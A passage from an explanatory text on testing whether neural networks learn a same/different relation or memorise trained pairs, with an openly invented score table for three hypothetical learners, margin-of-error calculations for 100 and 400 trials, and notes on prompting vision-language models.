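- **Near-copies with the relation reversed.** Fifty are trained "same" pairs in which one mug now has a chip, so the right answer becomes "different". The other fifty are trained pairs of a whole and a chipped mug with the chip removed, so the right answer becomes "same".

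The table gives invented scores for three learners. The third compares only the average brightness of the two pictures.

| Test pairs | Exemplar learner | Rule learner | Brightness learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| New, same kind | 60% | 95% | 94% |
| New, another kind | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Near-copies, relation reversed | 15% | 90% | 92% |

The learners perform alike on the trained pairs. On new photographs, the exemplar learner does somewhat better than chance because some of the new objects look like old ones. On the near-copies it scores 15%, far below chance, because each test pair closely resembles a trained pair with the opposite answer. Guessing would not produce so low a score, so this result identifies the exemplar learner much more clearly than a low score on new items could. The brightness learner passes the near-copy test because a chip changes the brightness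 slightly. It fails only on the drawings, where it answers "same" to every pair and gets half right.

With 100 trials, the margin of error matters. For a score *p* on *n* trials, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The 95% margin of error for a score of 60% on 100 trials is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 10 points, so the exemplar learner's 60% on new photographs is barely distinguishable from guessing. With 400 trials the margin shrinks to 5 points, and the score is clearly above chance. The difference on the near-copies, 15% against 90%, is clear even with 100 trials. The trials must use 100 different pairs, because repeating a pair gives no new information if the network always answers it the same way. The margin also applies only to the network tested. One of five training runs of the best transformer in Tartaglini and colleagues' study did much worse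 than the rest, so supporting a claim about a design requires testing several networks.

Real scores may fall between the columns. Yan and Zhou's symmetry network was right on 81% of altered shapes, too many for a pure exemplar learner and too few for a reliable rule. In such cases, the experimenter should score the two halves of the near-copies separately. A network that gets the restored mugs right and the newly chipped ones wrong may be comparing the pictures but ignoring small differences, as Geiger and colleagues predicted. Or it may be unable to detect the chip, which the experimenter can check by training it to pick out the chipped mug.

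An experimenter can give a vision-language model the same test without training it further by putting the training pairs in the prompt as labelled examples. The labels should be nonsense words, because the word "same" would reveal which relation to use.
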